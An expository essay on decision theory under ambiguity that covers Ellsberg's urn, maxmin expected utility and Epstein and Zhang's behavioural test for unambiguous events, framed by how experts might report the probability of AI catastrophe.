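# Reporting Expert Estimates Under Ambiguity: Precise Probabilities or Ranges, and the Case of AI Catastrophe

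## Risk, ambiguity and what an expert can report

Experts often have to say how likely an event is when they have little evidence. They can give a point estimate, such as 7%, or a range, such as 1% to 30%. Which they should give is an old question in decision theory, the study of how people choose, and ought to choose, when they do not know what will happen. The question now comes up in discussions of the chance of AI catastrophe, an event in which advanced AI kills a large share of humanity or ends its future.

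An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting fires among similar houses. This gives a base rate, the observed frequency of an event in a class of comparable cases. AI catastrophe has no base rate, so any figure for it rests on judgement, and judgement based on thin evidence may not yield a single number. Decision theorists approach the problem through bets. Someone who attaches a probability to an event will bet on it in an orderly way, while someone who does not may bet differently. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, used this difference to build a test that identifies, from a person's choices, which events they attach a probability to.

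### How Savage reads a probability off choices

The statistician Leonard Savage worked out the standard theory in 1954. It starts with a state space, a list of the ways the world could turn out, each described in enough detail to settle everything that matters to the choice. An event is a set of these states. For example, "it rains tomorrow" is the set of all states in which it rains tomorrow. An act is a choice that yields an outcome in each state, so mathematically it is a function from states to outcomes. A bet is a simple act that yields a good outcome if some event occurs and a worse one if it does not.

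To find out which of two events a person thinks more likely, an observer can offer the same prize on either event and see which one the person picks. The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, illustrates this with a cricket match in which a die decides who bats first. Australia bats first if the die shows a one, and England does otherwise. A person who would rather win $10 if England bats first than if Australia does seems to think England more likely to bat first, whatever their reasons.

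One choice proves little, though, because a person who is indifferent between betting on heads and on tails may think them equally likely, or may only have noticed that the worst outcome of either bet is the same. Savage therefore put conditions on the whole pattern of a person's choices. One is that the size of a prize must not affect which event they prefer to stake it on. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts have the same outcome when some event occurs, changing that shared outcome must not change which act the person prefers. The thought is that the person is equally well off with either act if the event occurs, so only what happens if it doesn't occur can give a reason to prefer one of them.

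Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, count seven such postulates. A person who satisfies them all ranks acts as if by the sum

$$\sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(E_i)$$

where $u(x_i)$ is the utility of outcome $x_i$, and $\pi(E_i)$ is the person's subjective probability for the event that brings it about. Only one probability measure $\pi$ fits the choices. Nothing in the argument calls for repeated trials or statistics. So if the postulates hold for an expert on AI, that expert has a probability for AI catastrophe whether or not they care to state it, and a range could only mean that they find it hard to read their own mind.

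### Risk and ambiguity

Economists had earlier doubted that everything could be reduced to probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of instances, either by calculation (a fair die) or from past statistics (fires). He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others to group. His standard example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. Knight conceded that one can always form a class by being lax about what counts as similar, and so could tabulate how often factory extensions succeed, but he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on that tally. Anyone who wants to derive a base rate for AI catastrophe from the record of earlier technologies has much the same difficulty. They can count the cases, but much of the disagreement is about whether the cases are comparable.

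According to *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013), Knight thought that people facing uncertainty still form their own probabilities and act on them, even though they lack an *objective* probability. Later writers often credit him with the idea that such people have no probabilities at all, which the paper, following earlier historical work by LeRoy and Singell, calls a misreading. Knight considered a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each, and held that in a wager this man would have to treat the chances as equal.

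Decision theorists now distinguish risk from ambiguity by what a person does with the evidence. Uncertainty about an event is risk if the person attaches a probability to it, and ambiguity if they do not attach a single probability. AI catastrophe is plainly a case of Knight's uncertainty, but under these definitions it could be risk for one expert and ambiguity for another.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg looked for a case in which reasonable people would not bet as if they had probabilities, and found one using an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in an undisclosed proportion. (Ellsberg's own colours were red, black and yellow.) Someone will draw one ball at random. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or $100 if it is blue? And would you rather win $100 if it is blue or green, or $100 if it is red or green?

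Most people choose red over blue, and blue-or-green over red-or-green. Both times they pick the bet whose chances they know, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. But no single set of probabilities fits both choices. If $r$, $b$ and $g$ are the probabilities of the three colours, choosing red over blue means $r > b$. Choosing blue-or-green over red-or-green means $b + g > r + g$, and subtracting $g$ from both sides leaves $b > r$. The contradiction holds for any value of $r$, and for anyone who would rather have the $100 than not.

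The choices break the sure-thing principle, which says that a payment shared by two bets should not affect which one a person prefers. Bets on red and on blue both pay nothing if the ball is green. If that shared payment rises to $100, they become bets on red-or-green and blue-or-green, and the person's preference flips. It flips because only the combined number of blue and green balls is known. A bet on blue-or-green therefore has a known chance of winning, while a bet on just one of those colors does not.

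Ellsberg's preferences also violate probabilistic sophistication, a weaker condition than Savage's theory. A person is probabilistically sophisticated if they use one probability measure to work out the chance of each outcome under every act, and then rank acts only by the outcomes and their chances. They need not maximize expected utility, so they can depart from Savage's theory and still assign a probability to every event.

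To see whether people who choose this way are just making a mistake, Ellsberg put the problem to leading theorists and gave them time to think. Moscati and Zappia recount that Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the postulates, that Howard Raiffa broke them, felt guilty and corrected his choices, and that Jacob Marschak and Savage himself broke them and stood by it. John Chipman had already run an almost identical experiment, whose results Ellsberg took as strong support, and many more experiments followed. Machina and Siniscalchi describe one in which MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls between 20% and 50% and found violations most common at 33%, where the known and unknown bets are most evenly matched. Studies of actuaries, executives and trade union leaders also found a general aversion to ambiguity. The effect is weaker, but still present, when people price each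 bet separately instead of comparing two side by side.

Raiffa's reply to the violators is still the standard one. If you toss a fair coin and bet on red when it lands heads and on blue-or-green when it lands tails, you win with probability one half, whatever colour comes out of the urn. The same is true if you use the two bets you turned down, blue on heads and red-or-green on tails. The two gambles are therefore equivalent, even though you preferred each component of the first to its counterpart in the second. For anyone offered the coin toss, this seems merely to restate the conflict more sharply. Critics such as Brewer answered that it has no force against someone who cannot choose which side of the event to bet on.

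### Sets of priors and the worst case

People with Ellsberg's preferences do not have one probability for blue, but they may have a set of priors, which contains every probability measure they regard as admissible when their evidence doesn't justify picking one. Ellsberg spoke of the distributions that still seem "reasonable". Suppose a person is sure that 30 of the 90 balls are red and thinks that between 10 and 50 are blue, which leaves between 50 and 10 green. The probability of winning a bet on blue then ranges from 1/9 to 5/9, and the same range applies to a bet on green.

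| Bet | Fewest winning balls (of 90) | Most winning balls (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 |
| Blue | 10 | 50 |
| Red or green | 40 | 80 |
| Blue or green | 60 | 60 |

If the person values each bet at its worst case, red is worth 30/90 and blue 10/90, so they choose red. Blue-or-green is worth 60/90 and red-or-green 40/90, so they choose blue-or-green, which completes Ellsberg's pattern. The exact limits of 10 and 50 do not matter much. Machina and Siniscalchi note that any set of probabilities produces the pattern if it fixes red at one third and includes values for blue both below and above one third.

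The worst case for blue is an urn with 10 blue balls, while the worst case for red-or-green is an urn with 50 blue balls, so the person is not assuming a single pessimistic urn. The worst-case values of an event and its complement therefore need not add up to one. For blue and not-blue they are 10/90 and 40/90, which add up to 50/90. The missing 40/90 is the width of the range for blue.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this way of choosing into a general theory. A person with a set of priors $C$ gives an act $f$ the value

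$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_s u(f(s))\,p(s)$$

and picks the act with the highest value. The rule is called maxmin expected utility because the person maximises a minimum. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from postulates about preferences, as Savage had done for expected utility. They relaxed the counterpart of the sure-thing principle and added a condition they call uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two acts, they like a random mixture of the two at least as much as either. The urn shows why someone might. A bet on blue and a bet on green are equally murky, but a coin toss between them wins with probability one half on either colour, which makes an overall chance of 30 in 90 that the person can be sure of.

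Looking only at the worst case is extreme, so theorists also use a mixture known as α-maxmin. It puts weight α on the lowest expected utility and 1−α on the highest. For a bet with a prize worth 1 and a loss worth 0, that comes to

$$\alpha\,\underline{p} + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{p}$$

where $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ are the ends of the range. With α equal to 1 this is maxmin. In the urn above, a bet on blue is worth (50 − 40α)/90, which is less than the 30/90 for red whenever α is more than one half. At exactly one half the person is indifferent, and below it they prefer the ambiguous bets.

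### Belief, evidence and attitude

An observer can't read someone's range off their bets the way Savage reads off a probability, because different combinations of range and weight α can produce the same bets. Take the cautious person who values blue at 10/90 and red-or-green at 40/90. We described them as allowing 10 to 50 blue balls and looking only at the worst case. They could also allow anything from 0 to 60 and put weight 5/6 on the worst case. For blue that gives 5/6 of 0 plus 1/6 of 60, which is 10, and for red-or-green 5/6 of 30 plus 1/6 of 90, which is 40. The two descriptions agree on every act that depends on the colour of the ball. For this reason, Machina and Siniscalchi warn against reading α as a pure measure of how much someone dislikes ambiguity.

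A third description uses a point estimate. Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of the expected value under a person's best estimate and the expected value in the worst case, with more weight on the estimate the more confident they are in it. If the best estimate is 30 blue balls, the set runs from 0 to 60, and the estimate gets a weight of one third, the values are again 10/90 and 40/90. So the same bets could come from someone with a range of 10 to 50, someone with a range of 0 to 60, or someone who would say "one third" if asked for a number but has limited confidence in it.

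An expert who reports on AI catastrophe might therefore be trying to convey any of three separate things. One is a belief about how likely the catastrophe is, which may be a single probability or a set of them. Another is the weight of evidence behind that belief. Knight insisted on separating forming an estimate from judging its value, and Moscati and Zappia point out that Ellsberg's thesis credited the economist John Maynard Keynes with anticipating ambiguity in remarks on the weight of arguments. Weight can change while the best estimate stays the same. In Ellsberg's worked example, a sample from the urn raises a person's confidence in their estimate from 1/4 to 3/4. On a scale where the bet on red is worth 2, the bet on blue rises from 0.5 to 1.5, although the person's best guess is still that blue and red are equally likely. More information does not always reduce ambiguity, which can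 also be high when there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts.

The last component is ambiguity attitude, which is how much a person likes or dislikes betting on ambiguous events. Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, measures aversion relative to a probabilistically sophisticated person, who serves as the neutral benchmark. A person's attitude can vary across events. In several experiments that Machina and Siniscalchi review, people disliked ambiguity about a small chance of a loss but liked it about a small chance of avoiding one. If an expert says "30%" because a false reassurance would do more harm than a false alarm, the number looks like a belief but partly reflects an attitude of this kind.

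An expert who reports only "7%" states a belief without the evidence behind it. "Between 1% and 30%" is harder to interpret, because it may be a set of priors, a best guess with a margin for weak evidence, or a range that the expert has stretched upwards out of caution. In principle, an expert can report the set of priors and leave the attitude to ambiguity to whoever has to act. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* shows how one set of priors can serve two different rules. Under the unanimity rule, a person calls an act better only if it does at least as well as the alternative on every prior in the set. Under the maxmin rule, they go by the minimum expected utility across the set. With 10 to 50 blue balls in the urn, the unanimity rule gives no ranking of red and blue, since blue wins on some priors and loses on others, while maxmin picks red. Because the set is the same in both cases,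 the caution comes from the rule. This division of labour works only if the expert keeps their own caution out of the endpoints, and their bets on the urn's colours would not reveal whether they had.

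## A test from choices: which events get a probability

In Savage's theory, the theorist lists the events in advance, and anyone who satisfies the postulates has a probability for every event on the list. The person's choices determine only what those probabilities are. In 1992 the economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler replaced the sure-thing principle with a weaker condition, so that people who depart from expected utility could still count as having probabilities, but they kept the fixed list. Epstein and Zhang, writing in *Econometrica* in 2001, complain that the fixed list makes both theories less subjective than they look, because people differ in which events they attach probabilities to as well as in the probabilities themselves. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices may well give red a probability of one third and blue-or-green two thirds, while having no probability for blue.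 Someone else may think all three colours equally likely. A fully subjective theory would tell these two people apart by their choices alone.

Epstein and Zhang wanted a definition of ambiguity that refers only to a person's choices and does not assume a particular model of choice such as maxmin. An observer should be able to take any event and check whether it is ambiguous, and the person should be probabilistically sophisticated about the unambiguous events. The theory does not supply the state space, so whoever applies the test must first translate real options into acts on some list of states. Epstein and Zhang left open whether two translations of the same situation could lead to different verdicts.

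### The definition

The idea comes from Ellsberg's urn, where raising the prize on green from nothing to $100 makes most people switch their bet from red to blue. Epstein and Zhang treat this switch as the mark of ambiguity about green.

Let $T$ be the event under test and $T^c$ its complement, and write $\succsim$ for "is at least as good as". Take any two events $A$ and $B$ that lie inside $T^c$ and do not overlap, any act $h$, and any outcomes $x^*$, $x$, $z$ and $z'$. The event $T$ is unambiguous if

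$$
\begin{pmatrix} x^* \text{ on } A\\ x \text{ on } B\\ h \text{ on the rest of } T^c\\ z \text{ on } T\end{pmatrix}
\succsim
\begin{pmatrix} x \text{ on } A\\ x^* \text{ on } B\\ h \text{ on the rest of } T^c\\ z \text{ on } T\end{pmatrix}
$$

always implies

$$
\begin{pmatrix} x^* \text{ on } A\\ x \text{ on } B\\ h \text{ on the rest of } T^c\\ z' \text{ on } T\end{pmatrix}
\succsim
\begin{pmatrix} x \text{ on } A\\ x^* \text{ on } B\\ h \text{ on the rest of } T^c\\ z' \text{ on } T\end{pmatrix}
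$$

and if the same holds with $T$ and $T^c$ exchanged throughout. Otherwise $T$ is ambiguous.

The two acts in a pair pay the same on $T$ and on the part of its complement outside $A$ and $B$. One act pays $x^*$ on $A$ and $x$ on $B$, and the other swaps these prizes. If $x^*$ is the better prize, the person is choosing whether to stake it on $A$ or on $B$, so the choice shows which of the two they think more likely. The observer then changes the prize on $T$ from $z$ to $z'$ in both acts and checks whether the choice changes. If the person has a probability for $T$, the prize on $T$ should not affect whether they think $A$ more likely than $B$.

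A single reversal makes $T$ ambiguous, so an observer can demonstrate ambiguity with two choices. Showing that $T$ passes is much harder, because the test covers every choice of $A$, $B$, $h$ and the prizes. The test also applies with $T$ and $T^c$ exchanged, so an event and its complement pass or fail together, as they should, since anyone who gives an event probability $p$ gives its complement $1-p$.

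On $A$ and $B$ each act must pay a single prize, because otherwise the choice would reflect more than likelihood. A problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows why. In Savage's version there are 100 numbered tickets. One act pays a middling prize whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, five times the middling prize on tickets 2 to 11, and the middling prize on the rest. People typically choose the first act, but when tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either act, they typically switch to the second. Changing a shared prize reverses their ranking even though they know the chance of every ticket. The reversal comes from their attitude to risk, so it would be odd to conclude that they find tickets 12 to 100 ambiguous. Epstein and Zhang's test does not count this reversal as a sign of ambiguity, because the two acts don't swap a pair of prizes between two events.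 The first act pays the same on ticket 1 as on tickets 2 to 11. Zhang had earlier proposed a stricter test that does count it, and under that test many people who have a probability for every event would still be classified as facing ambiguity.

The prize must also be constant on $T$, since the question is about $T$ as a whole. A person can know that 60 balls are blue or green without knowing how many are green, and changing the prize on green alone would introduce that uncertainty.

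The prizes on the rest of $T^c$ can be anything. Someone with a probability for $T$ has no reason to reverse their preference whatever those prizes are, and some reversals appear only with certain prizes. Epstein and Zhang enlarge Ellsberg's urn to 150 balls by adding 60 that are white or yellow. Suppose the person knows there are as many white balls as blue, thinks there could be 10 to 50 blue, and judges each bet by the fewest winning balls it could have. If white and yellow pay nothing, that number is 30 for red and 10 for blue, so the person prefers red. If green also pays, it is 40 for red-or-green and 60 for blue-or-green, so the preference flips. But if white pays $100 throughout, red has 40 and blue has 20 when green doesn't pay, and red has 90 and blue has 70 when it does. The person prefers red both times, and an observer who tried only these prizes would miss the ambiguity about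 green.

### Three colours

The cautious person from Ellsberg's original urn of 90 balls follows maxmin, with a set of priors that allows 10 to 50 blue balls. The table gives the smallest possible number of winning balls for each bet.

| Event under test | Prize on that event | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | $0 | Red: 30 | Blue: 10 |
| Green | $100 | Red or green: 40 | Blue or green: 60 |
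| Red | $0 | Blue: 10 | Green: 10 |
| Red | $100 | Blue or red: 40 | Green or red: 40 |

Green fails the test because the person prefers the first bet when green pays nothing but the second when green pays $100. Blue fails in the same way, with the colours swapped.

The two comparisons for red show no reversal, but to pass, red must show none in any comparison. It does pass, because red has probability one third on every prior in the set. Raising the prize on red from $z$ to $z'$ therefore adds $\tfrac{1}{3}\left(u(z')-u(z)\right)$ to the expected utility of each act on every prior, and so to its worst case. Both acts gain the same amount, so whichever was ahead stays ahead. The same argument works for blue-or-green, with two thirds in place of one third. For this person, the events that pass are red, blue-or-green, the empty event and the whole state space, which are exactly the events whose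 chances Ellsberg disclosed.

The argument also holds without the urn. *Ambiguous Events and Maxmin Expected Utility* (Amarante and Filiz, 2004) points out that if a person follows maxmin, any event that has the same probability under every prior in their set will pass the test.

### Four colours and the λ-system

A person may have a probability for each of two events but not for both happening together. Zhang illustrates this with an urn of 100 balls, which are red, blue, green or white. The person knows only that red and blue together make 50, and that green and blue together make 50. So green and white together must also make 50, as must red and white. Apart from events that are certain or impossible, these four pairs are the only events whose chances the person knows.

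Red-or-blue and blue-or-green overlap in blue, and there could be anywhere from 0 to 50 blue balls. Suppose the person narrows this to between 10 and 30, which leaves 20 to 40 red, equally many green, and as many white as blue. Green always pays $100, and the person chooses whether red or white also pays $100. If blue pays nothing, choosing red gives at least 40 winning balls and choosing white gives exactly 50, so a cautious person chooses white. If blue pays $100, choosing red gives at least 70 winning balls (all but the white ones) and choosing white gives at least 60 (all but the red ones), so the same person chooses red. Blue fails the test because changing what it pays reverses the person's choice between red and white.

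Mathematicians call a collection of events with the right structure a λ-system, or Dynkin system. A collection $\mathcal{A}$ of events is a λ-system if

1. the whole state space $S$ is in $\mathcal{A}$,
2. whenever $A$ is in $\mathcal{A}$, so is its complement, and
3. whenever $A_1, A_2, \dots$ are in $\mathcal{A}$ and no two of them overlap, their union is in $\mathcal{A}$.

The second and third conditions match what a person can do with probabilities they already have. They can subtract an event's probability from 1 to get the probability of its complement, and they can add the probabilities of events that exclude each other. But the probabilities of two events don't generally determine the probability that both happen. Someone might have a probability for a drought next year and another for an outbreak of crop disease, but no view on how strongly the two are related, and so no probability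 that both happen. They would then also have no probability that at least one happens, because that depends on the probability of both.

Savage, and later Machina and Schmeidler, worked with a σ-algebra, which is also closed under intersections. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) states that a λ-system closed under intersections is a σ-algebra. The older proofs rely on being able to intersect any events, so Epstein and Zhang could not reuse them and instead used a separate result of Zhang's on λ-systems.

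The definition alone does not guarantee a λ-system, because two events that exclude each other can pass while their union fails. Kopylov, in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, describes a person who ranks bets on three colours, from best to worst, as green-or-red, blue-or-red, blue-or-green, green, red, blue. Green passes, because this person prefers red to blue whether or not green pays. Red passes, because they prefer green to blue whether or not red pays. But green-or-red fails along with its complement, blue, because the person prefers green to red when blue pays nothing and red to green when blue pays. Epstein and Zhang needed further conditions on preferences to prevent this.

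### The axioms

The first of the six axioms is Savage's P3, under which a person's ranking of prizes does not depend on the state in which they receive them. For any event the person does not regard as practically impossible, they prefer one prize to another outright if and only if they prefer to receive it when that event occurs, as long as the acts being compared have the same outcomes otherwise.

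The test depends on this. A person who wants an umbrella when it rains and sunglasses when it doesn't will put the umbrella on rain and the sunglasses on sunshine, however unlikely they think rain is, so an observer can't infer from their choice which event they think is more likely. P3 also ensures that changing the prize on $T$ cannot change which of $x^*$ and $x$ the person would rather have on $A$. If a ranking reverses, the cause must then be how the events combine, as blue and green do in Ellsberg's urn, rather than how the prizes combine.

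Epstein and Zhang admit that their definition does not apply when P3 fails, as it may for bets on human extinction, and that they therefore did not reach a model-free definition. They defend P3 on the grounds that it assumes much less than maxmin or any other specific rule. They add that Machina and Schmeidler's notion of probabilistic sophistication already contains a similar condition, even though that condition has little to do with the use of probabilities.

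The other demanding axiom, small unambiguous event continuity, requires a rich supply of unambiguous events. It applies to unambiguous acts, whose outcomes depend only on unambiguous events. Suppose the person prefers one such act $f$ to another, $g$, and pick any outcome, however good or bad. Then the state space must divide into finitely many unambiguous events, each so small that replacing what $f$ or $g$ pays on any one of them with that outcome does not overturn the preference. Within each of these events, $f$ must pay a single outcome, and so must $g$.

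Ellsberg's urn on its own does not meet this condition. Its smallest unambiguous event, apart from the empty one, is red. Someone who prefers $100 for certain to $90 for certain will usually switch to the $90 if the other option pays nothing when the ball is red. Adding a coin that can be tossed as often as necessary solves this problem. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible outcomes, each with a probability of just under one in a thousand, and more tosses make the events as small as needed. The person must also treat combined events such as "red, and the coin lands heads then tails" as unambiguous, which is reasonable if the coin has nothing to do with the urn.

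Richness lets an observer turn a ranking of events into numbers. If the observer knows only that someone would rather bet on blue-or-green than on red, then red could have any probability below one half. Ten tosses of the coin narrow this range considerably. If the person would rather bet on red than on 341 of the 1,024 possible sequences, but would rather bet on 342 of them than on red, then red has a probability between 0.3330 and 0.3340.

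The richness axiom also excludes some events that pass the test even though their probability is uncertain. In the four-colour urn, with 10 to 30 blue balls, red-or-green passes although it covers anywhere from 40 to 80 balls. There are always as many red balls as green and as many blue as white, so swapping prizes within either pair never reveals the uncertainty. Amarante and Filiz studied such events for people who follow maxmin, under some technical conditions on the priors. They proved that if an event passes although the priors give it different probabilities, it contains no smaller unambiguous event. The richness axiom requires that unambiguous events can be divided into smaller unambiguous ones, so someone who follows maxmin and satisfies the axiom cannot have any such events. Amarante and Filiz also found that in their setting the events that pass always form a λ-system.

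This demands a lot of anyone's preferences, since it requires infinitely many unambiguous events. Some later theories require less. *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Probability* (Chew, Sagi and Wang, 2021) derives probabilities on finite collections of events, starting from pairs of events whose prizes a person is always willing to exchange.

The remaining four axioms are milder. Nondegeneracy requires the person to strictly prefer some outcome to another. Weak comparative probability is Savage's condition, restricted to unambiguous events, that the size of the prize does not affect which event a person bets on. Monotone continuity applies to a shrinking sequence of unambiguous events, such as "the first $n$ tosses all land heads" as $n$ grows. The part common to all the events must also be unambiguous, and bets on the events must approach a bet on that part.

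Two dice illustrate the last axiom, strong-partition neutrality. Suppose a person doesn't care how prizes are arranged among the faces of either die, and thinks each face of one is as likely as the matching face of the other. Under the axiom, any list of six prizes is then worth the same to that person on both dice. Arguably, a good definition of "unambiguous" together with richness should be enough to yield probabilities without this axiom. Epstein and Zhang suggest that needing it may mean their definition captures only some aspects of the idea.

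### The theorem

Their main result, Theorem 5.2, concerns a person whose preferences satisfy P3. Such a person satisfies the other five axioms if and only if two things are true. The events that pass the test form a λ-system $\mathcal{A}$, and there is a unique probability measure $p$ on $\mathcal{A}$ such that the person is probabilistically sophisticated about unambiguous acts. That is, they rank these acts by

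$$U(f) = W(P_f)$$

where $P_f$ lists the possible outcomes of $f$ with the probability that $p$ gives to each, and $W$ is some way of valuing such lists. $W$ has to be continuous, and it has to rise when better outcomes become more likely. It need not be expected utility, so people who make Allais's choices fit the theorem as well. The measure $p$ can also cut any unambiguous event in any proportion, which is where the richness axiom shows up in the result.

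The person's choices now determine both which events get probabilities and what those probabilities are. Machina and Schmeidler's theory is roughly the special case in which every event passes the test. Epstein and Zhang also see the theorem as a foundation for the distinction between risk and ambiguity that economists trace to Knight, with unambiguous acts falling under risk and all other acts under ambiguity.

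According to Kopylov, the theorem does not hold exactly as stated because its axioms are too weak to guarantee a λ-system, but strengthening the richness axiom fixes this. Nehring, in *Is it Possible to Define Subjective Probabilities in Purely Behavioral Terms?*, raises a deeper worry with examples in which people make Ellsberg's choices on events that pass the test, even when there are plenty of such events.

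Kopylov also proved a version that works. He lets the unambiguous events form a mosaic, a looser structure than a λ-system. A mosaic must contain the union of two events only when both belong to the same division of the state space into unambiguous events. He uses a different form of the richness axiom and drops monotone continuity and strong-partition neutrality, which he considers Epstein and Zhang's least appealing assumptions. He still obtains a unique probability on the unambiguous events and probabilistic sophistication about the acts built from them.

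His proof includes a recipe for computing the probability of an unambiguous event $A$ from bets. Divide the state space into unambiguous events, each of which the person would rather not bet on if they could bet on $A$ instead, and use as few of them as possible. If $\nu(A)$ is that smallest number, then

$$\frac{1}{\nu(A)} < p(A) \le \frac{1}{\nu(A)-1}.$$

With a coin added to Ellsberg's urn, dividing the state space into events that are each less likely than red takes four events, because three events with probabilities below 1/3 cannot add up to one. So red has a probability above 1/4 and no higher than 1/3. Cutting red into smaller pieces and adding up their lower bounds gives a sharper estimate. "Red and heads" and "red and tails" each need a division into seven, so each has a probability above 1/7, and red's is above 2/7. Ten tosses cut red into 1,024 pieces, each of which needs a division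 into 3,073, and the bound rises to 1,024/3,073, or about 0.3332. The probability of red is the limit of these sums. Unlike Savage's construction, which divides the state space into equally likely events, Kopylov's does not need any two events to be equally likely.

### What the theorem leaves open

Apart from P3, nothing in the theorem restricts how a person ranks ambiguous acts. Two people could satisfy the axioms and agree about the coin and about red, while one values a bet on blue at 10/90, using the worst case, and the other values it at 50/90, using the best. Epstein and Zhang consider this a virtue, because a theory of probability should not include assumptions about how people choose when they have no probabilities. It also makes their theorem compatible with maxmin and many of its competitors.

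The theorem is only partly useful for reporting an expert's view, because it gives a probability for events that pass the test but neither a probability nor a range for events that fail. When an event fails, an observer learns that the expert's bets don't fit a single probability for it, but not whether a range of 1% to 30% or 5% to 10% would describe the expert's view.

A person's bets can fit a probability on several different collections of events, so an observer who skips the definition and looks for any such collection may pick an ambiguous one. For example, someone may bet consistently within each of two urns while preferring the urn whose contents they know. The observer cannot tell from the bets within each urn which urn is ambiguous.

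### Attitudes to risk and to ambiguity

Once choices have sorted the events, Epstein and Zhang can define two attitudes that are easy to run together. Their definition of risk aversion uses only unambiguous acts. Let the outcomes be sums of money. A person is risk averse if, for every unambiguous act $h$,

$$\int h \, dp \;\succsim\; h,$$

which means that they like receiving the expected value of $h$ for certain at least as much as $h$ itself. A bet of $100 on red has an expected value of about $33.33, so a risk-averse person would take $33.33 in cash over the bet, or be indifferent. This is the textbook definition, except that the probability measure and the acts it applies to both come from the person's choices.

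Ambiguity aversion concerns how a person ranks unambiguous acts against all the others. As in Epstein's earlier paper, the neutral benchmark is someone who is probabilistically sophisticated about everything. Write $\succsim_{ps}$ for the ranking of such a person. Someone with ranking $\succsim$ is ambiguity averse if there is a benchmark for which

$$h \succsim_{ps} f \quad\text{implies}\quad h \succsim f$$

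for every unambiguous act $h$ and every act $f$, and likewise for strict preference. If even a person who doesn't care about ambiguity prefers $h$, then someone who dislikes ambiguity should prefer it too, since $f$ can only have lost some of its appeal. A person is ambiguity loving if the implication runs the other way, from preferring $f$ to preferring $f$. In the earlier paper, the modeller had to name the unambiguous events before applying a definition like this.

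The cautious person at Ellsberg's urn meets the definition. A suitable benchmark is an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities who gives each colour a probability of one third. Both value every unambiguous act identically. The cautious person never values any other act more highly than the benchmark does, because they judge each act by the worst composition they consider, and those compositions include 30 red, 30 blue and 30 green. So whenever the benchmark prefers an unambiguous act to some other act, the cautious person does too.

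A person can like risk and still dislike ambiguity. For example, they might prefer a bet that pays $100 on red to $40 in cash, even though the bet is worth less than $40 on average, and still choose to bet on red rather than blue. For each kind of uncertainty, a person can be averse, be attracted, or show no consistent attitude, and Epstein and Zhang's definitions allow all nine combinations.

Their definitions do not distinguish a person who sees no ambiguity from one who sees it and doesn't mind. Both count as ambiguity neutral, and every event passes the test for both. Suppose someone allows for 10 to 50 blue balls but gives equal weight to the best case and the worst, which is α-maxmin with α equal to one half. They rank every act on the urn as if each colour had a probability of one third. If asked for an honest report on blue, they would give a range from 1/9 to 5/9, but they would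 bet like someone who is sure the probability is one third.

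## Where the test gives the wrong verdict, and its rivals

Critics have found examples where the test wrongly passes an event for which a person has only a range of probabilities, and others where it wrongly fails an event whose chance the person knows exactly. Some critics have proposed their own definitions.

### Two colours

An urn holds red and blue balls in an unknown mix. The state space has only two states, red and blue, and many people would call both ambiguous. To test red, an observer has to stake prizes on two separate events inside its complement. The complement contains only blue, so one of those events is blue and the other is empty. The person therefore chooses between a better and a worse prize on blue, with the same prize on red either way. Given P3, they take the better prize on blue whatever red pays. Red therefore passes the test as unambiguous, and so does blue, no matter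 what the person believes about the mix.

Epstein and Zhang accept this verdict. They call an event ambiguous only if some behaviour would reveal it, and with two colours they see no behaviour that clearly would. For example, suppose one person follows maxmin and thinks that red's share is between 20% and 80%. Whichever colour pays more, the worst case gives the better prize a weight of 0.2 and the worse prize 0.8. A second person is sure that half the balls are red but is pessimistic about gambles, and gives the better outcome of any even gamble a weight of 0.2. The two rank all acts on the urn identically, so no choice could show that only the first faces ambiguity.

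Bets on a fair coin distinguish the gloomy person from the cautious one. The gloomy person is indifferent between betting on heads and on red. The cautious person values a bet on heads at half the prize and a bet on either colour at a fifth of it, so they would rather bet on heads or tails than on red or blue. No probabilities fit those choices, because red and blue can't both be less likely than an even chance. With a coin available, behaviour therefore reveals the ambiguity and Epstein and Zhang's reply no longer covers the case, but red still passes the test.

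### A range that passes

The reason is a counterexample by Nehring, which Amarante and Filiz set out in full. In it, a person who follows maxmin has beliefs with three separate parts: the probability $t$ of an event $T$, which can be anything from $a$ to $b$, where $0 < a < b < 1$; a set of priors for what happens if $T$ occurs; and another set for what happens if it doesn't. Neither set depends on $t$.

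Take an act $f$ that pays $z$ on $T$, and let $m(f)$ be its worst-case expected utility if $T$ does not occur. Then

$$V(f) = \min_{a \le t \le b}\big[\,t\,u(z) + (1-t)\,m(f)\,\big].$$

Since $1-t$ is always positive, $V(f)$ rises whenever $m(f)$ rises. So between two acts that both pay $z$ on $T$, the person prefers the one with the higher $m$, and $z$ doesn't affect which one that is. The same argument works with $T$ and its complement swapped, because $t$ is always positive too. So $T$ passes the test, even though its probability could be anything from $a$ to $b$.

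The urn with the coin has this form. $T$ is red, the range runs from 20% to 80%, and the coin is fair whichever colour comes out. The test uses only the person's comparisons between events inside the complement of $T$, so it never compares $T$ itself with anything. Someone can be certain that heads and tails are equally likely if the ball is blue while having very little idea how likely blue is.

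Nehring conjectures that this problem reflects inherent limits on any strictly behavioural method of identifying probabilistic beliefs under ambiguity, rather than a fault specific to Epstein and Zhang's definition.

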